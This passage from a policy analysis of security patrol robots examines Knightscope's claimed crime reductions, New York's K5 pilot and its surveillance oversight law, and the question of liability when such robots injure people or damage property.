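| Los Angeles County police department | 48 crime reports, 120 citations | 26 crime reports, 38 citations |
| Parking structure in downtown San Francisco | 20 crimes a month | 2 crimes in 12 months |
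| Major hospital network | 2 crimes a week in its car parks | No crimes in the first year |
| Las Vegas housing complex with 640 units | In the top three for 911 calls | Out of the top ten |
| Santa Clara Towers (offices) | 10 vehicle break-ins or acts of vandalism a month | 90 per cent fewer |
| Aloft Hotels | Frequent vandalism, blamed on a nearby homeless encampment | No incidents |

A fall from 20 crimes a month to two in a year is far too large to be explained by chance. Even the drop from 48 reports to 26 would happen by chance only about 1 per cent of the time, assuming the two periods were equally long and the crimes independent. Something probably changed at these sites, and it may have been the robot.

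But the sheet gives no dates or comparison sites, so other causes are hard to rule out. If the San Francisco garage's good year was 2020, fewer cars would have been parked there because many owners were working from home. A client worried enough to lease a robot may also have repaired the lights, trimmed the hedges or hired more guards in the same month. Figures from a similar garage nearby without a robot would have indicated how much crime fell anyway.

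Some of the measures are themselves weak. The 68 per cent drop in citations in Los Angeles County could mean that people behaved better or that the police officers who write them spent less time there. The Las Vegas complex could have left the top ten because other properties got worse, or because residents began pressing the robot's button instead of dialling 911. At Aloft, the vandalism may have stopped because the encampment moved. If the robot caused the move, the hotel benefited, but the problem may have moved to another block, as in San Francisco.

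Knightscope also chose which clients to include on the sheet, and Dublin is not among them. Among hundreds of clients, some would see crime fall sharply after leasing a robot even if robots had no effect, and those clients would be the most likely to write a testimonial. The six results are a good reason to run a proper trial at similar sites, but they do not show what the next client should expect.

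### Theatre and reassurance

Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, told 404 Media that patrol robots are "security theater, more optics than results", a symbol that someone is doing something about crime. He accepted that their visible cameras can sometimes deter crime without the expense of a salary, but said it was not clear that robots prevent or solve crimes better than people do. Steve Rosta, a retired highway patrol officer who co-owns an Ohio company that supplies human guards, also thought the cameras might deter people or catch a crime on video, but he still preferred "boots on the ground".

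Even a robot that can do little to stop a theft can deter thieves as long as they overestimate it. The effect may fade once they learn that little happens when they ignore the robot. A three-month pilot might therefore overstate how much the robot would deter theft in its second year.

Huntington Park's police chief reported less crime, and some people there and in Marcu and colleagues' interviews said that a robot made them feel safer or would do so. Feeling safer matters even if the crime rate stays the same. A garage with one crime every ten months poses little danger even without a robot, so a driver who stops being afraid there has not been misled about the danger.

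Reassurance becomes harmful when people rely on help that will not come, as in Huntington Park. Some robots make a street look less safe, as the humanoid did in the Seoul study. A client should survey the neighbourhood as well as the people who use its garage, because a survey of users alone will miss those who now park elsewhere.

Even where patrol robots do reassure people, that justifies only some of what the robots do. A large, brightly lit machine nearby with a working call button can make a driver feel safer without reading her licence plate, logging her phone or keeping video of her for 30 days. Deterrence through visibility does not need those functions either, so clients who want them have to show that the recordings help to solve crimes.

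### What a fair test would take

Research on cameras and guards gives some idea of what to expect from patrol robots. *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention*, a 2019 review by Eric Piza, Brandon Welsh and colleagues, covered 40 years of studies that compared areas with and without cameras. On average, crime fell by about 13 per cent in the areas with cameras relative to the others. The effect was largest in car parks, and it was larger where staff actively watched the pictures or the owners also took other measures.

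A K5 in a car park with an attentive remote monitor might reduce crime about as much as such cameras. It might do better because people notice it, or worse because it is on the wrong floor most of the time. Most of the reductions listed on Knightscope's sheet are 90 to 100 per cent. Reductions that large would make the robot many times more effective than the average camera scheme, which is a reason for scepticism.

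Guards have had a stricter test, a randomised trial of security patrols at railway stations in south-west England that Barak Ariel and colleagues reported in 2017. Crimes reported by victims fell by 16 per cent, while police detections at the patrolled locations rose by 49 per cent. A client that counted only the detections would have thought the guards had made the stations more dangerous. A robot trial should likewise rely on victims' reports, because the robot's own alerts will rise with its patrols.

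Dublin's police chief told the advisory committee that departments collect data in different ways, so his department compares its performance with its own past performance, not with other cities'. That is a fair objection to comparing Dublin with Columbus, but a city can still compare its own garages with one another. Leased robots are easy to move, so a client could randomly choose which garages get one each month. The client would need to leave a gap between placements in case the effect lingers, as Morrison suspected in Salem, and count crimes on the surrounding streets in case thieves move there.

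The number of garages needed for a trial depends on how much crime they have. Suppose that each garage normally has four crime reports a month and a robot would cut this to three. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the trial would need about (1.96 + 0.84)² × (4 + 3) ÷ (4 − 3)², or 55, garage-months with a robot and as many without. Ten garages, with robots in five of them at any time, could provide that in 11 months. The trial would need to run longer if crimes came in clusters.

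The same trial could also test a cheaper alternative, such as signs reminding drivers to lock their cars or gate arms like those at Rock Cress. The vehicle was unlocked in 34 per cent of the thefts from vehicles that Dublin's police had recorded by August 2025. Signs or gate arms might prevent as much crime as a robot without filming anyone. If they did, a robot would be hard to justify to the people it records, even if it also worked.

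For a garage with one crime every ten months, the same formula gives about 2,200 garage-months on each side of the comparison, or more than 180 years. No city could run that trial, and a client with such a safe garage cannot honestly promise that a robot will reduce crime there. The client could still count how often people press the call button, how quickly someone answers and how many cases the video helps to solve. Dublin's police already keep a similar count for their fixed licence-plate readers, which they credit with more than 130 investigative successes since summer 2024.

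## Who gives permission before a robot is deployed

A city that tries out a patrol robot usually cannot know in advance whether it will reduce crime. Someone still has to decide whether the robot may film strangers in the meantime. Nobody can ask every commuter who passes through a subway station, so a public body may decide on their behalf. Such a decision is collective permission, and it should meet five conditions:

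- The public learns what the robot does, where and for whom before it starts work.
- People can object while the decision is still open.
- Written rules limit what the robot may do and for how long.
- Someone independent checks whether the client follows those rules.
- Someone other than the robot's backers can stop the deployment.

A fair vote can justify putting a patrol robot in a station, but this collective permission does not mean that each person the robot films has consented. A commuter who spoke against the robot at every hearing still has to walk past its cameras if the vote goes the other way, and tourists and children have no vote. The advantage of deciding collectively is that no single passer-by can veto a measure that most residents want.

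People vote for a mayor for many reasons, so electing one is weak evidence that voters approve of police robots. New York's Eric Adams announced his police robots, including the K5, more than a year after taking office, so the people who elected him in 2021 were not voting on them. A mayor might still claim to have permission because voters chose him partly to run the police, and a city that held a hearing on every purchase would buy very little.

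### The Times Square pilot

Mayor Adams announced the K5 robot on 11 April 2023 and launched it at the Times Square subway station on 22 September. According to *Mayor Adams Makes Public Safety-Related Announcement*, from the NYC Mayor's Office, the robot would patrol from midnight to 6 a.m. for two months, spend the first two weeks mapping the station, and stay off the platforms. Adams also promised that it would not record sound or use face recognition, and that its button would connect people to a live person at any hour.

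Sources disagree about how long the pilot lasted, partly because they count different things.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April 2023 | Police publish plans for a seven-month pilot |
| 22 September 2023 | Adams launches the robot |
| Early October 2023 | Patrols begin, according to the Daily News |
| 6 October 2023 | Date on the police deployment plan |
| Early December 2023 | Patrols end and the robot goes into storage |
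| 2 February 2024 | Newspapers report that it is no longer patrolling |

According to Sommerfeldt's Daily News report, *NYPD 'robocop' no longer patrolling following end of pilot program*, the robot patrolled for about two months under a six-month contract. The New York City Department of Investigation dates the pilot from 22 September to February, a period of more than four months, but the robot spent nearly half of that time in storage.

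Adams had said that "a police officer" would accompany the robot at all times, but in practice two did, according to Gothamist's *There's a new sheriff in Times Square … and it's an NYPD robot* and Sommerfeldt. The $9 an hour that Adams advertised covered only the robot. Even at the city's minimum wage, then $15 an hour, the two officers would have cost over three times as much as the robot.

The robot itself may also have cost more than $9 for each hour it patrolled. Adams said that the city paid only while the K5 was operating, according to amNewYork's *Mayor Adams, NYPD deploy robocop for 2-month pilot in Times Square*. But Sommerfeldt reported that the city was paying for the full six months, and a spokesman would not disclose the amount. In April 2023 officials had expected a seven-month contract to cost about $12,250. At that rate, six months would cost $10,500. If the robot patrolled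 six hours a night for two months, or about 366 hours, each hour would have cost about $29, not counting the officers.

Adams reasonably replied that the escort would end with the pilot. The officers could presumably deal with other problems in the station as they walked. But the expected saving depended on the K5 working without an escort, and the pilot never tested that.

It is also unclear what the robot added, since the station already had many cameras. At the robot's unveiling, Richard Davey, an executive of the transit authority, spoke of having "more cameras than a Las Vegas casino", Gothamist reported. He described the K5 as an extra set of eyes and a roving call box, and a detective hoped police would eventually use it to respond to 911 calls inside the station. Shane Ferro of the Legal Aid Society, which represents New Yorkers who cannot afford a lawyer, called it a gimmick and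 said the police had never explained what it could do that the existing cameras could not.

When the New York City Department of Investigation asked the police for the results of the K5 robot pilot, they supplied only the deployment plan, dated two weeks after the launch. Another city considering a K5 would therefore learn little from New York's trial. The police said they had no plans to use the robot again.

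### The POST Act and the 90-day rule

New York's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 gave the police two ways to introduce a device. For a new surveillance technology, they had to publish a draft impact and use policy at least 90 days before using the technology. The public then had 45 days to comment, and the police commissioner had another 45 days to consider the comments and publish a final policy. To enhance an existing technology or use it in a new way, the police only had to attach an addendum to a policy they already had, without inviting comments.

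The POST Act lets New Yorkers learn about a deployment and object to it, but neither of its procedures gives the public or the city council a veto. The law does not limit which technologies the police may use, and the police are free to disregard public comments, as City & State's *Inspector general* points out.

On 11 April 2023, the police added the K5 to their policy on "situational awareness cameras" through an addendum, with another addendum to the policy on thermal cameras. The robot was launched in Times Square 164 days later, so New Yorkers had more than 90 days' warning. They had no formal opportunity to comment.

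The police argued that the K5 merely combined existing technology. It moved cameras around a station that already had many, and added a way to call for help. At a council hearing in December 2023, they said that the law did not require a separate policy and comment period for each type of hardware. This argument has some merit, since the public would learn very little from a 90-day wait for every new camera model.

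But the policy they chose was a poor fit. It described cameras that let officers look inside barricaded or hazardous places before entering, while the K5 filmed ordinary commuters every night. Even with identical cameras, the K5 would have been recording different people for a different reason.

The public information about the robot was also unreliable. Adams said it would not record sound, but the police's written policy was to keep its video and sound for 30 days. The first addendum wrongly stated that the K5 took no biometric measurements, although it had a thermal sensor, which the New York City Department of Investigation counts as biometric. The police corrected this on 7 December, around the time the patrols ended.

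### The Inspector General's objections

In June 2023 the Legal Aid Society complained that the addenda were not enough and that the public should have been able to comment on the new devices. An independent Inspector General for the police, within the Department of Investigation, must audit police surveillance policies every year. Her May 2024 report covered the K5, Digidog and three other technologies: a launcher that attaches GPS trackers to fleeing cars, a phone app that checks fingerprints, and another that overlays police data on a camera view.

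She examined two policies for the K5, one on situational awareness cameras and one on thermal cameras. For Digidog, she examined the situational awareness camera policy, which had mentioned the robot since 2021. The police considered that mention sufficient, so they had not issued an addendum for the two new Digidogs they bought in 2023.

She objected mainly to grouping, the practice of covering several technologies with one policy. Grouping can deprive the public of a comment period and make it hard to tell which rules apply to which device. She accepted it only if the technologies were substantially similar in what they could do and how the police used them, and the policy named each one.

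The policy for Digidog, a police robot, treated it as a camera and did not mention that the new robots had arms that could open doors and lift 11 kilograms. It also left out two other devices the police had bought, a gas detector and a laser scanner that builds a three-dimensional model of a room.

Grouping technologies under one public policy even hid rules that might have reassured people. An internal police guide prohibited putting weapons on Digidog, but the public policy did not mention this. Under the public policy, only the Chief of Department could give approval, a requirement missing from the guide.

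The Inspector General was more lenient about the K5, agreeing that it was an enhancement or new use of existing technology and that an addendum was therefore the right procedure. This is debatable, because a robot on nightly patrol differs from a camera on a pole in what it can do and how police use it. The Legal Aid Society's *NYPD Violated Surveillance Technology Rules* presents her report as confirming that the city broke the law. That is accurate about Digidog, but she rejected the claim that the K5 needed its own policy.

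She did find the K5's policies incomplete. Both said the robot had no known health or safety issues, despite the earlier accidents involving a toddler and a fountain. The camera policy required a request and a supervisor's approval for each use, but the K5 patrolled every night under a plan the Chief of Transit had approved once. Without records of the pilot, she could not determine whether the police had followed their own rules.

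The Inspector General made seven recommendations. On 27 August 2024, the police accepted five and rejected two. The table shows their reply, taken from the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2025), and the recommendations' later status, taken from the 2026 report of the same title.

| Recommendation | Police reply, 2024 | Status, April 2026 |
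|---|---|---|
| 1. Give Digidog its own policy | Accepted | Implemented |
| 2. Complete the addenda for the other three technologies | Accepted | Implemented |
| 3. Disclose health and safety information if the K5 returns | Accepted | No longer applicable, as police no longer have the K5 |
| 4. Group only similar technologies, and name each one | Accepted | Implemented |
| 5. Review the existing grouped policies | Accepted | Implemented |
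| 6. Track whether use matches the policies and affects some groups more than others | Rejected | Rejected |
| 7. Describe how each technology, and not only its policy, may affect protected groups | Rejected | Implemented |

The police rejected the sixth and seventh recommendations because the POST Act did not explicitly require them. They carried out the seventh after the law changed. The sixth is still optional, though it would help an auditor find out what the police do with a robot after publishing its policy.

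### The amendments of 2025

The city council amended the POST Act in April 2025, and the changes became law in May without the mayor's signature. The New York City Council's *Local Law 56 of 2025* treats technologies that differ in function as distinct and requires a separate policy for each. One of its examples is "cameras attached to autonomous robots". This standard is stricter than the Inspector General's. If New York's police leased another K5 today, they would have to publish a draft policy 90 days in advance and accept comments for 45 days.

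The police must also name a device's maker and model unless that would endanger people or an investigation. Every year they must look for evidence of physical hazards, including by searching the internet, which would have quickly turned up the toddler collision.

*POST Act Amendments* (2025), a statement by the New York privacy group S.T.O.P., welcomed the changes as closing loopholes. However, the police can still use an addendum for enhancements, and they still initially decide what counts as an enhancement. If they list a product in more than one policy, they must now explain publicly why it is not a distinct technology.

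On 4 February 2026, the NYPD issued a separate policy covering Digidog and two other remote-controlled robots. *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026) rules out surveillance, routine patrol, crowd control and weapons. It also warns of collisions, falls and moving parts that can trap fingers, and says misuse could be fatal. The previous policy said there were no known safety issues.

The new rules are looser in one respect. Under the 2023 policy, only the Chief of Department could authorise Digidog, but the 2026 policy lets a supervisor in either of two specialist units do so. New Yorkers apparently had no separate chance to comment on the 2026 policy. NYPD's *POST Act* page describes it as "de-grouped" from the policy on situational awareness cameras and lists no comment period for it. The original policy's comment period closed in February 2021.

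### Whether public objections have any effect

New York first leased a Digidog in 2020, under Mayor Bill de Blasio, and its police used it three times in 2021. Some critics saw it as a symbol of aggressive policing in poor neighbourhoods, while others objected to its cost or the threat to civil liberties. Two council members, including the speaker, subpoenaed records about the robot. The city ended the $94,000 contract on 22 April 2021, according to The Deep Dive, a business news site. The mayor's office called the robot "creepy, alienating" and said it sent the wrong message.

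Two years later Adams brought Digidog back. He blamed the earlier withdrawal on "a few loud people" (Fortune, 2023) and said he would base his decisions on what was best for the city.

Adams had a point, since an outcry does not show what most residents think. People who dislike a robot are more likely to protest than people who are indifferent to it. But he offered no better measure of public opinion. The objectors won in 2021 by persuading one mayor, but this created no rule that bound the next one. The current limits come mainly from the 2025 law.

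San Francisco's 2022 dispute over lethal robots shows that requiring a vote can make a difference. A new state law required the city's Board of Supervisors to approve a policy on the military equipment the police already owned, including remote-controlled robots for bomb disposal and similar work. The police asked for permission to kill with the robots when lives were at risk and no other option would do. They said they had no plans to fit the robots with guns but might attach explosives, as Dallas police had done in 2016.

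On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted eight to three to let police use robots for lethal force. Protests followed, and on 6 December the board reversed itself, prohibited lethal use for the time being and sent the question back to a committee. The city's ordinances need two votes, and the second is usually a formality. Here, the week between votes gave people who had learned of the plan from the news a chance to get it changed.

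Objectors in San Francisco had no permanent protection either, because the board could have allowed lethal robots later. But the police would have had to ask the board again in public, whereas New York's mayor could bring back Digidog by announcing it.

### Laws that require a vote

San Francisco held its vote under a state law, California's Assembly Bill 481, in force since 2022. Before police acquire or use equipment the law lists, their city council or county board must approve a written policy at a public meeting. The police must post the draft online at least 30 days before the hearing. Each year after approval, they must report on their use of the equipment and hold a public meeting about it, and the elected body votes on whether to renew its approval.

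The elected body may approve the equipment only if it finds that no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians equally safe. For a patrol robot, the body would have to consider options such as better lighting or gate arms before the lease began.

It is less clear whether AB 481 applies to a K5. The law's list includes "unmanned, remotely piloted, powered aerial or ground vehicles". Digidog fits that description, but a police department could argue that a robot that follows its own route has no remote pilot. It would be odd to exempt a robot from the vote because it needs less human control, but the wording leaves room for that argument.

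Local surveillance ordinances can require approval for patrol robots because they define a technology by the information it collects, regardless of how it moves. In San Francisco, Oakland and some other cities, city departments need council approval to use surveillance technology. San Francisco's 2019 ordinance also barred its departments from using face recognition. In March 2024, however, San Francisco voters weakened the city's rules by passing a measure that lets police use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy for it. By then, officers may already depend on the technology.

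The table compares the main rules with the position of a private mall in a place without special local rules.

| Condition | New York's POST Act | California's AB 481 | Private mall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Draft policy 90 days before use | Draft policy 30 days before the hearing | Usually none before deployment |
| Objection | 45 days of comments | Public hearing | Complaint to the owner |
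| Written limits | Police write and adopt them | Police write them, elected body approves them | Owner's choice |
| Review | Annual independent audit | Annual police report and renewal vote | Owner's choice |
| Power to stop | Police or mayor, or council by a new law | Elected body | Owner |

A vote does not guarantee a good decision. Huntington Park's council approved a K5 whose emergency button did not at first reach the police, and San Antonio's approved one that did its job badly. But with a vote, residents know who made the decision and can question them about it, as Dublin's council members questioned their police.

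### Private owners

A mall owner in the United States can usually put a robot on patrol without any public process. One argument for this freedom is that the owner already chooses and pays for the guards and cameras, and loses business if shoppers stay away. Another is that councils would have little time for other work if every shop needed a hearing before changing its security.

The case for letting the property owner decide is weaker when people cannot easily go elsewhere. A tenant may have to cross a patrolled courtyard to reach her flat, and a patient may have only one hospital nearby, but neither can vote the owner out. Public authorities can sometimes intervene when a private robot leaves private land, as San Francisco did when it ordered an animal shelter's K5 security robot off the sidewalk. A city that lets a developer build more in exchange for an open plaza could also make rules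 on robots a condition.

Lawmakers can instead prohibit particular functions, whoever owns the place. The EU's AI Act restricts "real-time remote biometric identification", which means recognising people at a distance as they pass, for example by checking their faces against a list. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned police from doing this in publicly accessible places, including privately owned ones such as malls, with three exceptions:

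- searching for particular victims of crimes such as abduction or trafficking, or for missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack
- finding a suspect in one of the serious crimes listed in the act

Even then, police need two kinds of permission. Their country must have passed a law allowing such use, and a court or independent authority must agree that each search is justified. In an emergency, police can start without this approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the results.

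The ban would not affect a robot that only films people, and separate, looser rules cover searching stored video afterwards. The ban also does not cover a mall that runs live face recognition for its own security, but data protection law already restricts that use. The AI Act classes such systems as high-risk, which makes them subject to requirements on testing, documentation and human oversight. Those requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

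The United States has no comparable federal limit on what a patrol robot may do to passers-by. In 2026 it restricted foreign-made mobile robots on national security grounds, but this does not protect a shopper whose phone or licence plate is recorded by an American-made robot.

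## Who answers when a robot causes harm

Permission for a robot to patrol a place does not determine who is accountable if the robot hurts someone there. Accountability means that someone identifiable explains what happened, can face a sanction and repairs the harm. These roles may fall to different parties, and some may go unfilled. For example, an insurer can pay for an injury without anyone explaining how it happened.

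### The collision at Stanford Shopping Center

On the afternoon of 7 July 2016, a K5 robot and a 16-month-old boy collided at the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto. His parents spoke to a local television station, and *K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall* (Crowe, 2016) summarised the station's report. On 13 July, Knightscope (2016) published what it called its first incident report.

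| | The family's account | Knightscope's account |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | The robot hit the boy's head | The robot veered left to avoid him, and he ran backwards into its front |
| The robot's reaction | It did not stop and kept moving forward | It stopped, and resumed its patrol once his guardians had fetched him |
| Injuries | A swollen right foot, which the robot had run over, and a scraped leg | A scraped leg and a bruise with minor swelling |

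Knightscope supported its account with data from the robot, which showed no vibration alert and no motor fault of the kind an obstacle would cause. But the company also said that the boy ran into the robot and fell. Since the sensors did not flag that contact, which both sides agree took place, the missing alert is weak evidence that no wheel touched his foot. The missing motor fault may be better evidence, but to judge that, an outsider would need to know how much resistance triggers a fault.

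Knightscope held the sensor data but published neither the log nor any video with its report. There is no sign that anyone independent examined the data. The mall reportedly withdrew its robots while it looked into the collision, but it seems not to have published any findings.

The parents also said a security guard had told them the robot had hurt another child days earlier. In its report, Knightscope said the K5s had run for more than 35,000 hours "without any reported incidents". Both statements could be true if nobody reported the earlier injury to the company. But the guard's remark is second-hand, and no record of the other child has been found.

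Knightscope publicly apologised for what it called a "freakish accident". It said it had contacted the family several times without a reply, and invited them to its headquarters to meet the team. The company therefore gave an explanation and some repair, at least an apology. Nobody is known to have been sanctioned, and no lawsuit seems to have become public.

### Accidents that damaged property

In July 2017 a K5 patrolling the Washington Harbour, an office and shopping complex in Washington, went down some steps into a fountain. Nobody was hurt, and the main loss was the robot. Knightscope, which owned it, promised a free replacement and reportedly traced the fall to wheels skidding on loose bricks. As in Palo Alto, the company was explaining an accident from its own data. The loss was simple to settle because Knightscope had to pay only for damage to its own robot.

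A more recent accident damaged other people's property. On 28 September 2026, a police patrol robot in Goyang, South Korea, drove into a folding table in the square outside Hwajeong Station and broke about 20 flower pots. 김 (2026), in *도로 순찰하던 AI 로봇, 테이블 들이받아 화분 20여 개 '와장창'*, reported three days later that the robot had failed to recognise the lower part of the table as an obstacle. The police planned to pay for the damage through insurance.

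Within days, Goyang's police explained the incident and offered to make good the damage, but this was an easy case. Flower pots are simple to value, photographs of the damage had spread widely on social media, and the police did not dispute the facts. The pots were there for a city campaign to promote flowers and farm produce, so the claimant probably knew whom to contact, as a passer-by might not. Insurance also covers only the pots and does not improve the robot's ability to detect tables.

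### Finding out who gave the commands

Everyone knew whose robot it was in Palo Alto and Goyang, but a case in Cologne shows how hard it can be to establish who is responsible for a robot's movements. On the night of 10 October 2026, a humanoid robot about 120 centimetres tall, which was not a security robot, allegedly groped a 16-year-old girl on a busy street.

According to ABC News' *Police confiscate robot that groped 16-year-old girl* (2026), an Associated Press report, officers found the robot in a car boot and seized it, along with the phones of its suspected owner, aged 16, and a 19-year-old companion. The two had allegedly filmed the incident and streamed it with commentary. Police treated both as suspects but had not charged them by 13 October.

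RTL's *Roboter soll 16-Jährige begrapscht haben* (2026) confirms that detectives were investigating whether someone had steered the robot remotely. The Associated Press adds that someone may have programmed the movements beforehand. Videos show one of the young men repeatedly shouting at the robot and pulling it back. He may have been trying to stop it, or this may have been part of the show.

German law punishes sexual harassment only if it is intentional, so it matters whether someone meant the robot to move into the girl. Anyone who steered it into her, or programmed it to do this, would have used it as a tool. If the robot's software caused the movement unexpectedly, a prosecutor would have a much weaker case, though the girl might still have a civil claim against whoever took the robot into a crowd without proper control of it.

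The police had evidence to examine. Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *16-Jährige mit Roboter belästigt* (2026) reports that there were several videos and that the police had their own recordings. Daily Tribune's *Rogue bot* (2026), citing the BBC, says investigators were also checking whether the phones contained commands sent at the time. In Palo Alto, the robot and its data stayed with the company whose conduct was in question.

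Commands to a patrol robot can come from the client, a remote monitor or the maker. Without a log of who gave each command, a bystander wrongly ordered to leave could not tell which of them was responsible.

| Case | Who explained | Who faced a sanction | Who repaired the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto, 2016 | Maker | Nobody known | Maker apologised |
| Washington, 2017 | Maker | Nobody known | Maker promised a new robot |
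| Huntington Park fight, 2019 | Police chief, to reporters | Nobody known | Nobody known |
| Goyang, 2026 | Police | Nobody known | Police, through insurance (planned) |
| Cologne, 2026 | Police still investigating in October | Two suspects, not charged by 13 October | Unresolved |

### What the law already assigns

Some critics of automation argue that when many parties share control, no one ends up being blamed. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands". After a collision, the robot's maker can blame the client for using it in a crowded mall, the client can blame the maker's software, and a guard firm can point to the limits of its contract.

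Tort law, which governs compensation for injuries, has long dealt with accidents that have several causes. In California, where the boy was injured, his family would have several possible defendants.

The mall owes its visitors reasonable care. To win a negligence claim, the family would have to show that the mall failed to take that care and that this failure caused the injury. Leasing a robot from a specialist is not careless in itself, but continuing to run it unchanged after it had hurt a child might well be, so the guard's remark could have been important in court.

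The maker faces a stricter rule. Since *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), manufacturers in California have had to compensate people injured by a defective product even if they took reasonable care. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the state's Supreme Court extended this protection to bystanders. The court reasoned that bystanders need the protection at least as much as buyers do because, unlike buyers, they cannot inspect a product or choose a reputable maker.

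Knightscope cannot avoid this rule by leasing out the robot, because a year later the court applied the rule to companies that lease out products. The family would still have to show that the robot's design caused the injury. Knightscope would then have to prove that the benefits of the design outweighed its risks. Knightscope might succeed if the boy really ran backwards into the robot while it was steering away from him.

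Guard firms and remote monitors work for the client. Under the standard terms of Cobalt, another maker of security robots, the company reviews and responds to events as a service to the client. But a firm can also owe a duty to outsiders. Under a widely accepted American rule, a company that takes on a service needed to protect others can be liable if it performs the service carelessly and someone is harmed because they relied on it. Someone who kept pressing a call button instead of dialling 911 could invoke this rule.

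Police have more protection from liability. A California city can be liable when its employees' negligence injures someone, but not for providing too little police protection. A child hit by Huntington Park's K5 would therefore have a better claim against the city than the woman injured in the fight there, because her complaint would be that help did not come. People must also normally submit injury claims to a city within six months.

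Insurance often determines whether there is money to pay a claim. It can also make an explanation of what happened less likely, because a settlement may require the injured person to keep quiet.

### How the contracts divide the risk

The contract between maker and client affects which of them pays. The City of Huntington Park's *City Council Regular Meeting Agenda* (2018) includes a draft contract and the staff report that recommended the K5 robot. In the report's legal section, staff explained why the city did not need competing bids and otherwise referred council members to the contract. Elsewhere in the report, they wrote that the robot's software "does not require an employee to monitor" its activities throughout the day. After an accident, an injured person's lawyer could quote this as evidence that the city had chosen not to supervise the robot.

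The renewal form in City of Huntington Park's *Revised Knightscope Agreement* (2020) adopted the standard terms on Knightscope's website. An undated copy of those terms and a later version have almost the same rules on injuries. Whichever party "directly caused" an injury must indemnify the other (cover its losses) if an outsider sues over it.

If a K5 runs over someone's foot, who directly caused the injury is debatable. Knightscope's software was driving, but the city chose the area and the hours. The terms cap most of what the parties can owe each other at the amounts paid or payable under the contract, but the cap does not apply to the indemnity. The party that indemnifies the other controls the defence and any settlement, so someone who sues Huntington Park could end up negotiating with Knightscope. The bystander has not signed the contract and can sue either the city or Knightscope.

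Neither version of the terms requires Knightscope to carry insurance, though the company may well do so anyway. The city was stricter with other suppliers. For example, an agreement on the same meeting's agenda required a lobbying firm to carry liability insurance of at least $1 million per occurrence.

The terms also give the client ownership of the video, sound and incident reports. Knightscope owns everything else the robot collects or generates, and the client has no access to it. Vibration alerts and motor faults like those in the Stanford report would presumably belong to Knightscope. A city facing a lawsuit might therefore depend on Knightscope to find out whether its robot had braked. A court can order a party to hand over data regardless of the contract, but only if the data still exists.

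A client can punish a maker by leaving, but if it leaves early it still owes the fees for the rest of the term, unless it can show a serious breach that the maker failed to fix. The later version of Knightscope's terms also commits clients to joint marketing, including testimonials, which is awkward for a client that may have to explain an accident to the public.

### Where blame gets lost

The lawyers' reply is convincing when the injury is serious. The injured person can sue both the maker and the client and ask the court to order them to produce the logs. In California, each defendant found at fault is generally liable for all of the victim's medical costs and lost earnings, but only for its own share of the compensation for pain and suffering. The maker and the client can then argue about the indemnity between themselves.

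The reply is weaker for small injuries like the boy's. A $3,000 claim with a 50 per cent chance of success will bring in $1,500 on average, which may not pay for an engineer to interpret the robot's log. Small claims courts in California are cheap and hear individuals' claims of up to $12,500, but they offer little help in getting technical data from an opponent.

Tort law is weaker still when a robot does not physically injure anyone. If police question a man because of a robot's false alert, he may lose an hour and feel humiliated. He may have no claim even if he finds out that a robot was involved, since police can often lawfully question people because of an honest mistake. The critics are largely right that nobody answers for the harm in such cases, though the reason is usually a lack of evidence, money or a recognised kind of damage, more than the number of parties.

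### The revised EU directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 addresses the problem of evidence. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so a robot already on patrol by then remains under the 1985 directive. Knightscope sells only in the United States, but makers that supply European clients will have to comply.

As in California, injured people, including bystanders, can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. The directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A maker that still controls a robot through updates can be liable for a defect that an update introduces, even if the robot was safe when it left the factory.

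The rules on evidence would have mattered most in a case like the one in Palo Alto. A claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The boy's parents would not have needed to understand the K5's sensors to obtain its log. If the maker does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the maker proves otherwise. A court can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

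The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes, so a florist whose stock a robot knocked over would need another legal basis for a claim. An invasion of privacy alone does not support a claim under the directive. The directive also would not generally help someone whose call a remote monitor ignored, because the monitor provides a service, not a product. National law still governs claims against a careless client. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

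### "One accountable entity"

Knightscope advertises that its combined contract for robots, analysts and guards provides "one accountable entity", and it promises to be "answerable for the outcome, not the invoice". In its seven-level model, the remote supervisor is "the named individual on the receipt", which is the record of the event.

This could be valuable to a client. If a guard arrives late, the client knows whom to complain to without first working out whether the robot, the analyst or the guard firm was at fault. Knightscope also tells security chiefs that its log of decisions will benefit their finance director, insurer and board.

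Bystanders are missing from this list. The offer mentions no telephone number for them, no right to see the receipt and no compensation. Californian law lets an outsider enforce a contract made expressly for her benefit, but a passer-by would struggle to show that the client made the contract for her benefit. The company promises to publish its records "autonomously", but does not say who will be able to read them.

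A bystander might still benefit indirectly if one company supplies the robot, the monitor and the guard, because she would have one obvious company to sue and one set of logs to request. Her lawyer could also quote the advertisement. But relying on one company is risky if it cannot pay, and Knightscope has disclosed doubts about its ability to stay in business.

Naming a supervisor makes it harder for a company to blame "the system", but it can also direct blame at someone who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car designed to absorb a crash. If the software closes an alert before the supervisor sees it, her name on the receipt does not make her responsible for the decision. The receipt would also need to show who set the software's rules.

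### Attacks on robots and complaints about them

People who damage robots can usually expect a quick response. *Police Arrest Intoxicated Man After Brawling With Crime-Fighting Robot* (Reisinger, 2017) reports that when a man allegedly knocked over the K5 in Mountain View in April 2017, its alarms went off and Knightscope employees detained him until police came. Police arrested him for prowling and public intoxication, and the K5 returned to service with a few dents. In Huntington Park, officers had footage from the robot to help them find the people who attacked it.

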